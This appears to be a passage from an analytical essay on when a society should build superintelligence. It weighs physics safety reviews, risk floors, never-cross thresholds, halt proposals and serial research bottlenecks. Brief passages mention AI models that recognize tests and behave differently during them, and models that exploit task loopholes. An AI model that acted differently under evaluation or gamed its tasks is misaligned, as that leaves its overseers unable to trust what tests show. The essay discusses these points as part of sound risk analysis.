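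About 40 percent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which the designers expected to react. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they expected to contribute almost nothing. But the explosion's fast neutrons split lithium-7 nuclei and produced tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. This reaction supplied much of the bomb's energy.

Radioactive fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test spread over 7,000 square miles. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the evacuation of three atolls and puts the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. Public anger over the test contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

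The designers understood the underlying nuclear theory but had left an important reaction out of their model. Repeating the calculation more precisely would have made them more confident in the wrong answer. To find the mistake, they would have had to question their assumption about lithium-7 or measure how it reacts with fast neutrons. They could not have seen the mistake from their uncertainty range, which covered only what they knew to be uncertain.

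An error of this size would have exceeded the smallest safety factor in the 1946 report. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the Castle Bravo figure was a best guess, while the earlier calculation deliberately exaggerated the danger and had further barriers behind it. Castle Bravo shows that leading experts can be badly wrong when the stakes are high, but one failure is little evidence of how often they are.

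### The collider safety reviews

Physicists faced a similar problem when they built machines to smash atomic particles together at higher energies than before. In 1999 critics raised fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three of these fears in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

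The reviewers paid most attention to strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. A disaster would require that large amounts of strange matter be stable, that strangelets last long enough to do harm, that collisions at RHIC could make them, and that they carry a negative charge. Ordinary atomic nuclei would repel positively charged strangelets. The reviewers found theoretical reasons to doubt each condition.

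They also looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years. The review estimated that about 10²⁸ of these impacts were energetic collisions between iron nuclei, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned at RHIC. None has turned the Moon into strange matter. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz instead used collisions between cosmic rays in space. Dangerous strangelets from those collisions would have gathered in newly forming stars and made them explode. They calculated from the observed rate of stellar explosions that the risk from running RHIC for ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

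Both arguments have loopholes. The Moon's survival is not evidence of safety if only gold nuclei produce strangelets, or if the fast-moving strangelets that cosmic rays create break up before they come to rest. The argument from stars fails if strangelets decay on their way to a star but last long enough to do damage on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues, who rested their case mainly on theory, thought these assumptions unlikely and stressed that accepting them would not make a disaster more probable.

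Kent criticized how both groups had described their results. The limit of 2 in 100 million was an upper bound on the risk, and the true risk could have been zero. But if the bound is the only reassurance, people should ask whether they would accept a risk that high. For a population of six billion, a risk at that limit means 120 expected deaths. Dar and his colleagues had also written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, although at their limit about one catastrophe would be expected in that time. In the first version of their review, Jaffe's group had called bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 comfortable. They withdrew such statements after Kent's criticism, but he found no sign that Brookhaven sought new authorization based on the revised version.

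A deeper flaw went unnoticed until 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, all observers would live on planets that had escaped them. They avoided this problem by using estimates of when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculated that the risk was at most one in a trillion a year. Their result supported the earlier conclusion that RHIC was safe, but experts had relied on a flawed argument to reach it.

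### Layers of argument at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised new concerns about black holes. CERN's 2003 safety review relied on the prediction that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the 2008 review relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays instead. The change was sensible because no experiment has directly detected Hawking radiation, although most physicists accept it. It also suggests that the 2003 review, which found no conceivable risk, was more confident than its single main argument justified.

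Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had hit the Earth. That is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programs. For all the stars in the visible universe, the equivalent is about 10³¹ programs.

This comparison has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues filled the gap with several layers of argument:

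- Black holes should decay immediately, both through Hawking radiation and because the particles that formed them can form again.
- If they were stable, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and both still exist.
- If they were stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, would have stopped them. Any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago.

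In some theories, the black holes would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years anyway. Each layer of the argument therefore protects against a failure of the one before it, whereas one mistake anywhere in a single long argument could invalidate it.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure but thought the safety case for the LHC was incomplete. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it bold to assume a figure that low without a supporting argument.

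But a figure far below 0.15 percent seems reasonable. A mistake in the safety argument would not by itself mean that the LHC could create a dangerous black hole. Under standard gravitational theory, the LHC could not make black holes, and theories that allow them also predict their decay. Still, these reasons support only a rough judgment. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the 2008 reviewers, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Nobody can be that confident in an argument. If the chance of a flaw were one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the combined chance would be one in a trillion, or 10²⁸ times Mangano's figure.

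### What lowers an epistemic floor

A second argument lowers the floor only if it can still hold when the first is flawed. In the example of the one-in-a-billion estimate, suppose researchers find another argument with its own 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. If the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk drops from about one in a million to two in a billion.

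Shared assumptions can undo most of this gain. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both arguments rest on the same mistake, the total is about one in ten million. Adding a third argument that rests on the same mistake would not help. A shared weakness also disabled twelve generators at Fukushima at once. Kent warns that the RHIC case had this problem, because the reviewers needed some theory about strangelets to interpret the evidence from the Moon and stars. An error in that theory could have weakened both arguments.

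Dependence can also help. A type of black hole could cause trouble at the LHC, yet leave the Earth and Sun unharmed when cosmic rays made it, only if it were stable and lost its charge. Losing charge relies on physics very similar to that of Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about Hawking radiation, they are probably wrong about charge loss too, so the black hole would keep its charge and the second layer would hold.

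Natural experiments test the outcome itself, so they depend less on theory. But they exist only where something close to the planned activity already happens in nature. Cosmic rays provide one for colliders, but a newly designed machine or organism may have no natural counterpart, in which case its designers have to use other methods. Ord and his colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations and that a team of critics try to show that the danger is real. They also suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more frequent accidents. At the LHC, Ellis and his colleagues planned to use the first thousand heavy-ion collisions to test a central assumption about strangelets.

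More tests of the same kind are less useful. If an AI model can recognize a test and behave differently during it, running more of them won't show how it behaves outside tests. Only a method that does not depend on the model's behavior under test could show that.

New methods arrive irregularly, so an epistemic floor is likely to fall in steps. A society with a 10 percent floor would normally cross around year 24. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it should be willing to wait up to about sixty more years if it knew that a new method would then halve the floor. Binder's local test would miss this gain because progress with existing methods has almost stopped.

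### The chance of error is itself a guess

Critics can object that this reasoning replaces a calculated probability with invented ones. Compton's three in a million shows how easily people can mistake a baseless number for a result. In the one-in-a-billion example, the total risk depends heavily on the assumed chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. It is about 1 in 10,000 if that chance is 1 in 10, but only two in a billion if the chance is one in a million.

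Ord and his colleagues reply that even crude estimates can show when a calculated risk is too low to believe. They apply their method to their own paper and suppose, very pessimistically, a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. Even then, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses risks from AI, adds that decision-makers often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgments. They cannot avoid choosing when doing nothing is one of the options, and leaving out the chance of error amounts to assuming it is zero.

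The critics could also object that an error might mean the true risk is lower. That is correct for moderate risks, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Another worry is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and his colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to such a catastrophe, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out.

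These replies justify distrust of extremely small risk estimates, but they do not provide a reliable estimate to use instead. Past errors are some guide to how often arguments fail, but almost no guide to how likely a catastrophe is when a particular argument fails. Estimating that probability requires knowledge of the technology.

When the risks are a few percent, the choice of date depends less on the guess about how likely preparation is to achieve nothing. In the base case, if that chance is 5 percent, the best date is year 30 and the overall chance of success is 95.2 percent. If preparation has a 20 percent chance of achieving nothing, the best date moves only to year 28 and the overall chance of success falls to 92.4 percent.

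## When would a risk floor justify never crossing?

In the previous section's examples, a society facing a constant hazard should cross even when the risk floor is very high. Those examples count only humanity's eventual survival. If life without the technology also has value, crossing puts that value at risk, and a high enough floor makes never crossing the better choice.

### The never-cross threshold

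Let A be the value of life if the society never makes the transition and C the value of life after a successful one, and suppose that a failed transition is worth nothing. Crossing at a risk of p is worth (1 − p)C on average, so it beats never crossing only if (1 − p)C is more than A, or

p < 1 − A/C.

The same threshold applies when the society can wait. Until year t, a society that plans to cross in that year lives as it would if it never crossed, so the two plans differ only if it survives to year t. If A is still the same at that point, crossing then gains (1 − p(t))C − A. Planning to cross is therefore better than never crossing if the risk ever drops below 1 − A/C. Never crossing is best only if the risk always stays above that level, which means the floor f exceeds 1 − A/C.

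With Bostrom's figures for people now alive, A is 40 years and C is 1,400. The formula then gives a threshold of 1 − 40/1,400, the 97 percent mentioned earlier, so only near-certain doom would justify never building superintelligence. If success gave people just 60 years, perhaps because nobody had found a way to treat aging itself, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Bostrom uses this model to reject a comparison with Russian roulette that Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made in 2023. Someone who survives Russian roulette only keeps the life they already had, so C equals A, the threshold is zero and any risk is too high. Bostrom's heart patient, by contrast, gains years by surviving surgery and can reasonably accept some risk. The roulette comparison is fair only if life with superintelligence would be little better than life without it.

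The 97 percent figure also depends on giving full weight to years in the distant future. Bostrom also considers a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which halves the weight of a year of life for every 23 years of delay. At that rate, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 years as about 33, so the threshold drops to 44 percent. If life after success were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 72 percent.

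A failed transition might also be worth more or less than zero. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would not necessarily kill everyone, so people could accept a higher probability of misalignment than of extinction. If a failure is worth F, the threshold becomes (C − A)/(C − F). In the 60-year case, a failure that killed half of all people and left the rest with their usual 40 years would raise the threshold from 33 to 50 percent. A failure worth −40 years of ordinary life would lower it to 20 percent.

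### If only eventual success counts

In Binder's model, A is the chance that humanity survives indefinitely without crossing. If the hazard is constant, A is zero, so no risk floor below 100 percent justifies never crossing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar result for permanent stagnation, in which technology stops advancing. In their basic model the hazard depends on the state of technology, so if technology never changes, the hazard never ends and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. They imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today's, but people would relive the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century, and if the century were repeated enough times, one of these would presumably end in disaster.

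In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize studies that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. They accept, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk, because a stagnant society never runs the most dangerous experiments. But they find that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero, and that it remains positive as long as there is any state risk.

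In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a contributor objects that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and progress would first make it very high. This is right for any limited period. Suppose stagnation has a risk of 0.01 percent a year, while progress has a 50 percent risk over the next two centuries and is completely safe afterwards. Stagnation then gives the better chance of survival for about 6,900 years. Progress gives the better chance only over longer periods, which few governments would consider.

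The stagnation result also doesn't show whether a society should refuse a single technology. A society without superintelligence could still develop vaccines, detect new diseases and learn to avoid war, so its hazard might fall towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

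If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, humanity has an 87 percent chance of surviving indefinitely without the transition, so the threshold for never crossing is only 13 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, a floor of 10 percent and r at 0.1, the best time to cross is around year 26, but crossing then gives only an 87.2 percent chance of success, compared with 86.6 percent for never crossing. With a floor of 15 percent, the society should never cross.

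The threshold varies just as widely if the society measures outcomes in years of civilization. The table's figures are based on the assumption that a successful transition would give it a million years.

| What the society counts | Value of never crossing | Value of success | Never-cross threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining years of people now alive | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Remaining years, if success adds only 20 | 40 | 60 | 33% |
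| Remaining years, discounted at 3% a year | 18 | 33 | 44% |
| Years of civilization, hazard of 0.1% a year | 1,000 | 1 million | 99.9% |
| Years of civilization, natural hazards only | 870,000 | 1 million | 13% |
| Chance of surviving indefinitely, constant hazard | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Chance of surviving indefinitely, hazard of 0.1% halving every century | 0.87 | 1 | 13% |

Two people can agree that the risk floor is 30 percent and still disagree about whether to cross, because they expect different futures without the technology.

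### A planner who sometimes refuses

Economists have found much lower thresholds by looking at wealth instead of length of life. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a planner deciding whether to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The planner weighs faster economic growth against the risk that the AI takes over and destroys humanity. When nobody can reduce that risk to zero, the planner often prefers not to develop the AI at all.

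Whether a risk floor would justify never crossing depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption, c, as a multiple of what people need to survive. With high risk aversion, the value of consumption is 1 − 1/c, which can never exceed 1. People who consume 100 times the minimum have 99 percent of the greatest possible value, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above 1 percent. With lower risk aversion, the value is the logarithm of c, which has no upper limit. Going from 100 to 10,000 times the minimum doubles the value, which would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

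In their own calculations, the largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction ranges from about 5.5 to 91 percent with logarithmic value, and from roughly 1 to 13 in a million with high risk aversion. They prefer to assume that value has an upper limit, because most estimates of individual risk aversion support this. They also warn that nobody knows whether a person's attitude to ordinary economic risk is any guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

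The refusals also depend on two assumptions that favor refusing. First, the comparison world without transformative AI faces no existential risk and grows by 1.75 percent a year forever, much like the perfectly safe stagnation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize. Second, the planner gains only consumption from success. Bostrom cites the economist Charles Jones, who found that people would tolerate much more risk if AI also reduced mortality. The model makes a good case against risking humanity's survival for wealth alone, but it hardly applies to someone who expects superintelligence to cure aging or prevent other catastrophes.

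### Calls for an indefinite halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case against building superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. According to Growiec and Prettner, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy put the chance of doom at almost 100 percent. A risk that high would exceed Bostrom's 97 percent threshold, so by his criterion, never crossing would also be better than crossing now.

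But Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to refuse the transition forever. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to the book, they write that the problem of alignment, or giving an AI goals compatible with human interests, does not look fundamentally unsolvable to them. They think present-day humans are nowhere near solving it and cannot reliably tell a real solution from a false one, much as alchemists could not tell that their methods for making gold would fail. They favor halting AI development, enhancing human intelligence somewhat beyond that of Einstein or John von Neumann, and then giving many researchers with this enhanced intelligence years or decades to work on the problem. They are very uncertain whether this would succeed and want society to explore other approaches too.

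They therefore think that ordinary waiting doesn't lower the risk, but that a change in who does the research could. On their view, p(t) stays near 100 percent as long as people of present ability study present methods. Their position is better described as opposing the crossing until the curve changes than as opposing it forever.

MIRI researchers have also drafted a treaty for such a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

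- The coalition would ban any training of an AI model that takes more than 10²⁴ elementary calculations, and would approve and monitor training above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴.
- Owners could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips together, worth about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities.
- Governments would ban research that makes AI more capable in general, because better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability to about a third each year. Over ten years that is a factor of 59,000, so without the ban, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.
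- People could go on using existing AI systems and developing specialized ones, such as self-driving cars.

The draft suggests conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments might also want controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the system. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

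They also argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a strong reason to wait if waiting lowers the risk. It is a reason never to cross only if life without superintelligence is worth at least 90 percent as much as life after success. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a country that rejects a reactor can get nearly the same electricity from another kind of plant, so A is almost equal to C and even small risks are hard to justify.

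Public figures have also called for a conditional prohibition. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports an accompanying poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

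Signatories describe the statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Hardin's organization that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a call for a global ban rather than a temporary pause. The prohibition is a delay if researchers can reach the required consensus. If the risk floor is too high for scientists ever to agree, it is a permanent ban, even when crossing would be better than refusing.

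The head of a leading AI company now also accepts, in principle, that refusing to cross could be right. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, though they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

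Altman and Brockman's commitment ranks a future without superintelligence above one in which people have lost control, but it doesn't specify what chance of losing control would be too high. The threshold could be 1 percent or 90 percent. They also broaden the definition of failure, writing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Someone who counts that outcome as a failure will find a higher risk floor than someone who counts only extinction. This doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for never crossing, since people might still live well under such a system.

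### Is safe superintelligence impossible?

The most direct reason for a high risk floor would be that no method can make superintelligence safe. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot keep lasting control of a system much more intelligent than they are. If he is right, more research can reveal the danger but not remove it.

Proving this would be difficult. Computer scientists have shown that no general procedure can determine how every possible program will behave, but engineers can still prove that some programs designed for the purpose have particular properties. An impossibility argument would have to cover every design people might choose. It would also have to show that loss of control leads to disaster, because an uncontrollable system could still treat people well.

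A more plausible version of the argument is that safety may not last. A superintelligence that behaves well at first could fail later, for example after modifying itself. A successful transition then replaces the old yearly hazard, h, with a new one, k. If the society measures value in years of civilization, A is 1/h and C is 1/k, so the threshold is 1 − k/h. If k is half of h, a risk floor above 50 percent justifies never crossing. If k is larger than h, the society should never cross, even if the transition itself carries no risk.

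People are also unsure whether safety is impossible. If there is a 30 percent chance that it is, and preparation could otherwise remove all the risk, the floor is 30 percent. That is too low to justify refusal in Bostrom's 1,400-year case, and it falls just short in his 60-year case. A good argument, even without proof, can therefore justify refusal for someone who expects modest benefits, but not for someone who expects very large ones.

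### Are current methods the problem?

The treaty draft, like Yudkowsky and Soares, puts most weight on a different explanation, that the risk is high because of how developers now build AI. An automated training process produces a modern AI model's behavior by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read the model's goals from them. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still can't stop users from tricking models into forbidden behavior, or stop models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks. They expect much harder problems with more capable models, where people could not recover from a failure.

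These failures are good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence of a floor near 100 percent. A floor means that more work would not help, but methods could also keep failing because progress is slow. The concession that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially fits slow progress better than a floor. Having AI systems do the research wouldn't obviously solve the problem either. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no way to check its answer.

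If the floor comes from current methods, the best policy is to wait for better ones, even on Bostrom's measure. Suppose crossing with current methods always carries a 95 percent risk, while a new approach in fifty years would cut the risk to 10 percent. Never crossing gives people now alive an average of 40 more years, crossing today gives them 70, and waiting for the new approach gives them about 390, although 71 percent of them would die before it arrived. Waiting fifty years is still better than crossing today if the new approach has more than about a 6 percent chance of arriving.

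### Are institutions unfit to make the transition?

A technology that careful people could build safely may still be too dangerous in the hands of those likely to build it. Scher and colleagues describe AI companies as being in a race that none can leave unilaterally. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also fear that a successful superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it, which would make C much lower for everyone else. Growiec and Prettner add that the few political and business leaders who make the decision may be far more willing than the public to risk extinction.

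This argument supports delay better than permanent refusal, because a permanent ban also needs capable institutions. If governments cannot restrain a race, they probably cannot enforce a worldwide ban for centuries either. A ban is easier than a safe transition in some respects, because inspectors can look for large collections of chips without understanding how to make an AI safe. But a ban has to keep working, and with a 1 percent chance of collapse each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century.

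If a collapse led to a hurried or secret transition with a 50 percent risk, the ban would add half a percentage point a year to the background hazard, five times Binder's figure. Scher and colleagues recognize this problem and expect that leaders might one day have to choose between the danger of a secret project and the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### What a long halt could lose

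Bostrom's main reply to calls for a halt is that people keep dying and other dangers continue in the meantime. Both points are true, but they are not reasons to cross when the risk is above the threshold, because most people would then lose even the years they have left.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. A society could keep postponing superintelligence the way someone who has decided to swim may hesitate at the edge of cold water and keep deciding to wait a moment longer. Even if nobody changed their mind, the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, after which others like them would have taken over. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but that a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion might postpone indefinitely. The treaty draft would create such a body,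 and it leaves open the exact conditions for ending the halt.

In the base case, crossing today gives an 80 percent chance of success and waiting thirty years gives 96.1 percent. Suppose a permanent pause would eventually lead to certain extinction. The society should then reject the thirty-year pause if the chance of it becoming permanent is more than about 17 percent. If the background hazard instead halved every century, humanity would have an 87 percent chance of surviving indefinitely without crossing, so even a permanent pause would be better than crossing today.

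Supporters of a long halt can therefore reply that waiting adds little risk if the background hazard is very low. Even if natural extinction risk is at its upper bound, a century of waiting exposes humanity to very little of it. Bostrom makes a similar point about individuals with his example of slower aging, but he adds that even if people stopped dying altogether, it could still be best to launch eventually, because life afterwards might be much better.

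The reply is stronger for humanity as a whole than for people now alive, nearly all of whom would die during a century's wait unless medicine improved greatly. It also relies on an estimate that covers only natural dangers. Long waits would be as safe as that estimate implies only if a society brought the risks from nuclear war and engineered diseases close to zero without the help of superintelligence.

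## What if the research cannot be hurried by adding more people or money?

A society could fit thirty years of preparation into ten by hiring three times as many researchers only if they could work in parallel. Some research is serial: each step needs the result of the one before. A long chain of such steps, called a serial bottleneck, sets a minimum preparation time whatever the budget, and can keep the risk p(t) high for years before it drops.

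### How serial work limits speed

Suppose a research program would take one team twenty years. Five of those years are steps that must be done in order, and the other fifteen can be split among several teams. Five teams would finish in 5 + 15/5 = 8 years, and fifteen teams in six. The program would take at least five years with any number of teams, so hiring can speed it up at most fourfold.

Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a task is serial and N workers share the rest equally, the task goes faster by a factor of

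1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

which approaches 1/s as N grows. The law goes back to an IBM engineer, Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967). He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went on managing data, apparently in sequence. Designers of a specialized machine might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third. Extra processors could therefore make the machine only five to seven times as fast.

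Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems. On a machine with 1,024 processors, he and his colleagues ran three programs whose serial share was 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula predicts that such programs would run about 110 to 200 times as fast as on one processor. Gustafson enlarged the problems along with the machine, which added only parallel work, and reported speedups of more than 1,000 times. In the same way, a larger research staff could test more AI models in a year. But if a society must solve one particular problem before it can make the transition safely, the size of the task is fixed and Amdahl's limit applies.

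### Adding people to a late project

Amdahl's formula leaves out the time people need to learn the work and coordinate with one another. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks summed up his experience as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Experienced workers have to spend time training newcomers. If every worker has to coordinate with every other, n workers have n(n − 1)/2 links to maintain, so four workers have six times as many links as two.

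In Brooks's example, three people have four months for a task of 12 person-months, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain, and the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, so the team completes only two person-months of work, leaving seven for five people. If training were the only loss, they would finish 4.4 months after the start, compared with five months if nobody had joined. Brooks expected the extra work of redividing the task and testing it more to cancel this gain. With his numbers, about three person-months of extra work would be enough to cancel it.

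Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, argued that it holds only in the last phase of a project. He found a month of training absurdly long for a project two months old. He added that managers of late projects usually have far more time left than they think, so newcomers have time to become useful.

Data on open-source software support a weaker version of the law. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, studied 201 projects with more than 100,000 developers and found that individual developers tended strongly to be less productive in larger teams. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the central analysis with four software tools and found a negative relationship between team size and productivity with all four. A larger team can still produce more in total. For example, if each doubling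 of a team cut output per member by a quarter, sixteen times as many people would produce about five times as much.

These studies compare teams of different sizes and do not show what happens when a manager adds people late in a project. They also measure lines of code and similar quantities, which may have little bearing on deep research. Brooks's more general point applies better to research. He wrote that a project's sequential steps determine how many months it needs, while the number of independent subtasks limits how many people can usefully work on it.

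### Is alignment research more serial than capability research?

Alignment research may be more serial than research that makes AI systems more capable, meaning that more of its steps have to wait for earlier ones to finish. If so, hiring more people for both will speed up the development of a dangerous system more than it speeds up the development of the means to control it.

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes this argument about "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term at the time for superintelligence with good goals. He thought that building it would take more mathematics, and more insights that depend on earlier insights, than building an unfriendly AI, whose developers could put together many separate pieces and make more use of raw computing power. Slower economic growth would therefore help by leaving more calendar time for the serial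 work. He did not recommend trying to slow the economy, which he thought would have very small effects and could be risky.

Wei Dai gave a numerical example in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and each year the world does 10 units of work on unfriendly AI and one on friendly AI. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives after about 35. In both cases the world has done 100 units of work on friendly AI by then, so growth only reduces the number of years. That matters if the safety work is serial or if some other helpful development needs time.

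Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, gives a simple model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in independent five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. Researchers can work on all four at once, so the project takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves alignment one year short, even if that research also completes all 900 parallel person-years. In this model, a problem that makes up only 2.5 percent of the total effort can determine whether alignment is finished in time.

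Soares thinks that many people can largely work in parallel on observing how AI models behave, but that developing the right concepts for understanding minds is more serial. He compares this conceptual work to general relativity, where one person needed years to rethink a subject, and to fields of mathematics where a new generation had to grow up with flawed ideas before someone could replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of such rethinking, a rush of talented people in the last five years before AGI would come too late.

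His examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, and a commenter pointed out that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. Another participant replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it. Once someone finds a framework, many engineers could help apply it. This reply is reasonable if alignment needs such a framework, but other commenters doubted that. Some thought people reason badly from first principles and make progress mainly through experiments. Others suggested that practical methods good enough for today's AI systems could help researchers align slightly more capable ones, which could then help with the next.

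Capability research may also have steps that must be done one after another. If it does, safety researchers who speed up only the parts that can be done in parallel don't bring AGI much closer. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected to Yudkowsky that the case against growth depends on many claims that are unlikely to all be true, including the claim that a theory of stable goals will decide the outcome.

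The argument gives good reason to expect that some alignment work must be done serially, since few hard theoretical problems have been solved just by adding people. The evidence that this work will take longer than the serial part of capability research is much weaker. Soares chose the figure of 25 years for his model, and nobody has measured how long the serial work actually takes.

### Can faster researchers shorten the chain?

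When each step of research depends on the one before, adding researchers doesn't shorten the work, but it can still go faster if each researcher works faster. Katja Grace argued in her 2013 reply to Yudkowsky, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, that if the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have had to split up. Growth would therefore favor serial work, unless it speeds up other activities without helping people to think and prepare.

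AI researchers could have a much larger effect, because they might think many times faster than people. If they worked through every step thirty times as fast, a 25-year chain would take ten months. But some steps may have to wait for a training run or for people to check a result, and Amdahl's law would then apply again, with those steps as the serial part. If they made up a tenth of the chain and could not go any faster, they would still take two and a half years, and the whole chain would take three and a quarter.

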